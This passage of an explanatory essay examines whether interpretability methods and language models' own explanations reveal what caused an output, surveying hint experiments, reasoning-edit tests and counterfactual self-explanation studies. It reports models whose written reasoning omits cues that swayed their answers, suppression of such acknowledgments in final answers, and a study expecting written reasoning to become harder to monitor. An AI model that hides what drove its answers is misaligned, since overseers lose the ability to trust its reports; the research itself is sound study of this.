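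Joshi and colleagues sorted 186 claims from 50 papers by these levels and found that readers could interpret roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence supported. For example, researchers may write that they have found "the circuit" for a behavior when a patching experiment has shown only that changing some part shifts the output on average. This was a pilot study, and Joshi and colleagues inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use loosely. The results show that the language is often ambiguous, but they don't show that half of the findings are wrong.

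Joshi and colleagues mainly argue that unstated assumptions make it hard to predict when a result will hold elsewhere. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that fail when someone rephrases the question, and detectors of internal features that fail on new kinds of text. Others, including Neel Nanda, have proposed judging interpretability methods by their success on practical test tasks instead. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is little evidence of success on others unless the test rules out explanations that would work on the first and fail on the others. Hitchcock and Woodward gave the same reason for preferring explanations with greater invariance. This reasoning seems right, and the 2026 study of two-digit addition supports it, since the false carry variable passed on new sums and failed only when researchers tried a different intervention.

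Two of their points need qualifying. First, they say that claims about what would have happened in one particular run are largely impossible to verify. That may be true of claims about concepts such as honesty, because it is unclear which activations correspond to the concept. But anyone with access to the network can test a claim about a specific activation by overwriting it and running the same input again, with any random choices held fixed. Second, they stress that patching shows a part to be sufficient for a change in output, not necessary for the output. That is a good reason not to call a circuit the only one that could produce the output, but the circuit may still have caused it, because a cause need not be necessary when a backup would have produced the same result.

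### Whether networks have mechanisms to find

Researchers who use ablations, patches and graphs assume that dividing a network into parts is a good way to explain it. Kästner and Crook defended this assumption in 2024, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues take up their argument in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). On this view, researchers want to explain a network's behavior by its organized parts, as biologists and neuroscientists do with the systems they study. No single experiment can do this, so researchers have to combine many methods, test hypotheses and revise their theories, as Wang and colleagues did when they removed the name movers and found the backups.

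Some critics call the approach reductionist because it seems to explain a complex system by its smallest pieces. Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at many levels. A biologist can explain a behavior by organs, cells or molecules, and the lowest level isn't automatically the best. Yao (2021) makes a similar point in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, combining Woodward's interventions with Craver's mechanisms. On this view, the right level is the one where an intervention would make the difference the questioner asked about. The parts also don't have to form a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives an example from the 1990s, when researchers grouped the activations of some networks into a small number of states and described the networks by the transitions between those states.

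A more serious criticism is that a network may have no natural parts. When researchers train a larger set of features, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, and nobody has a principled way to decide which set is correct. Williams and colleagues conclude that we should stop looking for one true division of a network into parts and choose whichever best supports prediction, understanding and control for the purpose at hand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree, since their idea of explanatory faithfulness depends on each model containing one explanation to find.

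The pluralists seem right about the choice of level. Clerk D's rule and the full equations divide the loan model differently, and both are correct. But pluralism does not help when two explanations have the same purpose, work at the same level and still contradict each other. Méloux and colleagues designed their experiments to find such cases, and the two circuits for our applicant's refusal are another example. In these cases, the researcher has to check the actual run to see which parts were active and how changing only those parts affects the output.

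## Explanations a language model gives of itself

Most people who receive a network's output don't have the access needed to check which parts of the network were active in a run. If the network is a language model, they can ask it why it gave an answer, but the reply may be fluent and convincing whether or not the reasons in it produced the answer.

A language model can give its reasons before or after its answer. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*, and developers train *reasoning models* to do this at length. A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, and each piece can depend on everything before it, so reasoning written before the answer may help to produce it. An explanation written after the answer cannot have helped to produce it, but can still describe what produced it.

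### Three tests for a stated reason

On Salmon's account, written reasoning explains an answer if it is part of the process that produced the answer. The reasoning must also be relevant to the answer, unlike the chalk on the cue ball. Lewis's account suggests asking whether the answer would have been different without the reason the model cites. On Woodward's account, the stated reason should let us work out what the model would answer if the inputs changed.

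A statement can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the bank hands its decisions to a language model that treats every application form the same way our loan model does. Before refusing our applicant, it writes "One missed payment, so refuse." If researchers delete this sentence, the model grants the loan, so the sentence was part of the process and made a difference to the result. But the bank would also have refused an applicant with the same income and debt and no missed payments, so the refusal does not depend on the reason cited. The missed payment is still a cause on Lewis's account, through a chain in which the refusal depends on the sentence and the sentence depends on the missed payment. The statement does badly on Woodward's test, because a reader would wrongly expect a clean record to secure the loan.

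Suppose the model writes nothing before it refuses, and afterwards states clerk D's rule for granting loans. A reader could use this rule to predict every decision. But the statement did not contribute to the refusal, and it leaves out the steps that led to it.

### Adding a hint to the question

In the best-known experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors option C. When the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. The switch is evidence that the answer depended on the hint, so the researchers know one cause that a full explanation would include.

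Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found suggested answers and other cues swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned those cues. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned them in less than 2 percent of cases.

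Reasoning models still seem to acknowledge what influenced their answers more often than other models do. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

Young tested 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Another language model, used as a judge, found an acknowledgment of the hint in their reasoning in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with a model's size. It also varied with the kind of hint, and was 79.4 percent for a hint about a stolen answer key but only 35.5 percent for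 a false claim that the model had given the same answer before.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in this study, compared with 39 and 59 percent in two others. Young attributes the difference from Anthropic's figure to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Judging the same 10,276 cases by a second method raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. The figures are useful for comparing models or hints within one study, but no single figure is enough to measure how well a model reports its reasons.

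Users may see only the final answer, not the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. But the models were instructed to select exactly one answer, so some final answers may have left out the hint simply because they were short.

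### Whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these experiments fail to distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A few sentences cannot cover everything that affected an answer, but what they do cover may be accurate. The model would then be giving too little information, which Lewis lists as a separate shortcoming from giving false information.

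The distinction is right, but Lewis's contrastive questions make the omission look more serious. To ask why the model chose C rather than the answer it would otherwise have given is to ask what differs between the causal histories of the two answers, and the first difference is the hint.

For one of their two main pieces of evidence, Zaman and Srivastava had models answer each question many times and estimated how often at least one explanation would mention the hint. With the professor hint, the rate reached almost 90 percent at 16 attempts for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50 percent for two others. More attempts made little difference when the hint was a line of data containing the answer or a pattern of black squares marking it. They conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, at least for the professor hint.

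This evidence is weak. A model with only an independent 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint on each attempt would mention it at least once in 16 attempts 89 percent of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that chance alone would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, but it would not if the models almost never mentioned some kinds. People also normally read one explanation rather than 16.

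Their second piece of evidence is better. It uses *mediation analysis*, which separates the effect a hint has through the written reasoning from the effect it has by other routes. Let x be the plain question and xₕ the question with the hint, and let c and cₕ be the reasoning the model writes in response to each. If p is the probability the model gives to the hinted answer, then, averaging over many questions:

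direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint but keep the original reasoning. To measure the indirect effect, they remove the hint but keep the reasoning it led to. If p(x, c) is 0.1, p(xₕ, c) is 0.3 and p(x, cₕ) is 0.5, the direct effect is 0.2 and the indirect effect is 0.4.

With the professor hint, all three small models showed an indirect effect on all three sets of questions, even though their reasoning did not mention the hint. This indirect effect was often about as large as the direct effect. When the hint was a line of data containing the answer, the direct effect was generally larger, which suggests that the reasoning mostly justified an answer the model would have given anyway.

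So reasoning that leaves out the hint can still be part of the process that produced the answer, as Salmon's account requires, without being a good report of that process. For example, a professor's remark might lead a model to write a slanted argument for C, and the argument might then lead it to answer C. A reader of the argument would learn about the second step but not the first.

Another reply to the objection is to look for unfaithful reasoning without planting a cue. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) did this with standard test questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two logically opposed questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. For example, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it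 is shorter. They found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. The problem therefore doesn't arise only from artificial hints, although inconsistent answers alone don't show what caused them.

### Editing the written reasoning

Researchers can also change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in four ways with a language model of 175 billion weights:

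- They cut the reasoning short and asked for the answer at once.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.
- They reworded the reasoning.
- They replaced it with rows of dots.

The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of science questions and more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems. The dots did not improve the model's accuracy, so it was not simply benefiting from extra room to compute. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which counts against the idea that the model's wording carries hidden information.

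Cutting the reasoning has the same weakness as ablating one part of a network. The model may have used the text even if it could have found the answer without it, and the cut would not reveal this. Inserting a mistake is a better test because it gives the model something different to use. Mistakes changed the answer more often than cuts did on all eight sets of questions that Lanham and colleagues tried. We would expect this if the model could sometimes find the answer without the text, though a mistake can also mislead it in new ways.

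With ordinary questions, it is often unclear what answer should follow from an edited step. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) avoided this problem with a puzzle in which every step has one correct result. Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D, and the model writes down their order after each swap. Suppose the first step swaps boxes 1 and 2, which gives BACD, and the next swaps boxes 2 and 3, which gives BCAD. If Xin changes the first result to DACB, a model that relies on the written result will continue with DCAB.

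In the Qwen3 family, the smallest models, with 0.6 billion weights, followed the edit through to the answer only 16 to 18 percent of the time, while the largest, with 14 billion, did so 97 to 100 percent of the time. The small models followed fewer edits partly because they could not do the puzzle. But among models that could mostly do it, the larger ones followed edits more often, even when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to that point.

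Lanham and colleagues had found the opposite trend, with larger models relying less on their reasoning on most tasks. This is probably because the larger models could answer many of the questions without writing anything down. In Xin's puzzle, no model did better than chance without written steps when there were four or more swaps. A model's answer is therefore most likely to depend on its written reasoning when the task is too hard to do without it.

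Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, November 2026), an OpenAI study, examined how well models reason without writing and how far they can control what their reasoning shows. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing, as do models with certain design changes. Later training by trial and error, and training on text from other models, can increase models' control over what their reasoning shows. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but they expect written reasoning to become harder to use for monitoring as models become more intelligent. Xin's results do not contradict this, because they cover one puzzle and models of up to 14 billion weights.

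### Asking the model what would change its answer

Someone can ask a language model for a counterfactual explanation of its own output instead of searching over inputs for one. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) gives an example in which a model solves a math problem and then has to revise the problem so that the answer becomes 25. The correct answer to its revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26 when the researchers gave it that problem.

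They also found that a model's answer to its own revised problem can change if the earlier conversation is still visible, so a fair test requires a new conversation. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models this way on predictions about income, house prices and heart disease. Each task had only two to four inputs, so they could run a model on every possible case and find the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed its prediction.

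When the researchers asked only for a change that would reverse the prediction, the models usually gave one that worked, and did so in 97 percent of cases on the income task. But the changes were often far larger than necessary. To turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest possible value for every input in 46 percent of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest such change, the success rate on the income task fell to 36 percent, mostly because the changes were too small to reverse the prediction. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32 percent of the time on any task.

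For our applicant, the first kind of answer would be "You would have got the loan with an income of 1,000 and no debt." This is true but hardly helps. The second kind would be "You would have got the loan with an income of 31." This is false, and an applicant who relied on it could be refused again. Unstable predictions do not explain these failures. In one check, the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways, and 91 percent of the unsuccessful changes failed with every wording.

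A more recent study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), is more favorable. It reports that larger models are better at finding edits that change their own predictions. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and the edited texts stayed close in meaning to the originals. But even closer texts might also have changed the predictions, so these results do not show that larger models can identify exactly where their predictions change.

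### Predicting the model's other answers

A model that cannot find the exact point where its answer would change may still give reasons that help us predict its behavior. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this directly. They wanted to replace hint tests partly because newer models fall for hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to study. Young's 12 models still switched to the hinted answer in 20 to 45 percent of trials on average, so hint tests have not stopped working for all models. The new method has four steps:

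1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a second case from the same data that differs in one or two details, such as the patient's age.
3. Another language model predicts how the first will answer the second case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the second case, and the researchers check both predictions.

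They then calculate how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 85 percent with it, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25 percent. This measure is close to Woodward's standard because it shows how much an explanation helps someone answer what-if questions about the model.

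The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11 to 37 percent. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, explanations produced a gain of 36 percent, but even perfect knowledge of its most likely answers would have produced a gain of only 78 percent.

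An explanation can be helpful without drawing on special knowledge of the process behind the answer. To test for such knowledge, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 34.2 to 31.2 percent for the Qwen 3 models. The difference was consistent, so models do seem to have some information about themselves that other models lack, but explanations from other models still gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. The test also cannot distinguish processes that always give the same answers, as our two lenders' models do.

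The gains are also averages, and some explanations made predictions worse. Depending on the model, about 6 to 15 percent of explanations left all five predicting models with the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle is consistent with the first answer, so finding the problem required asking the second question.
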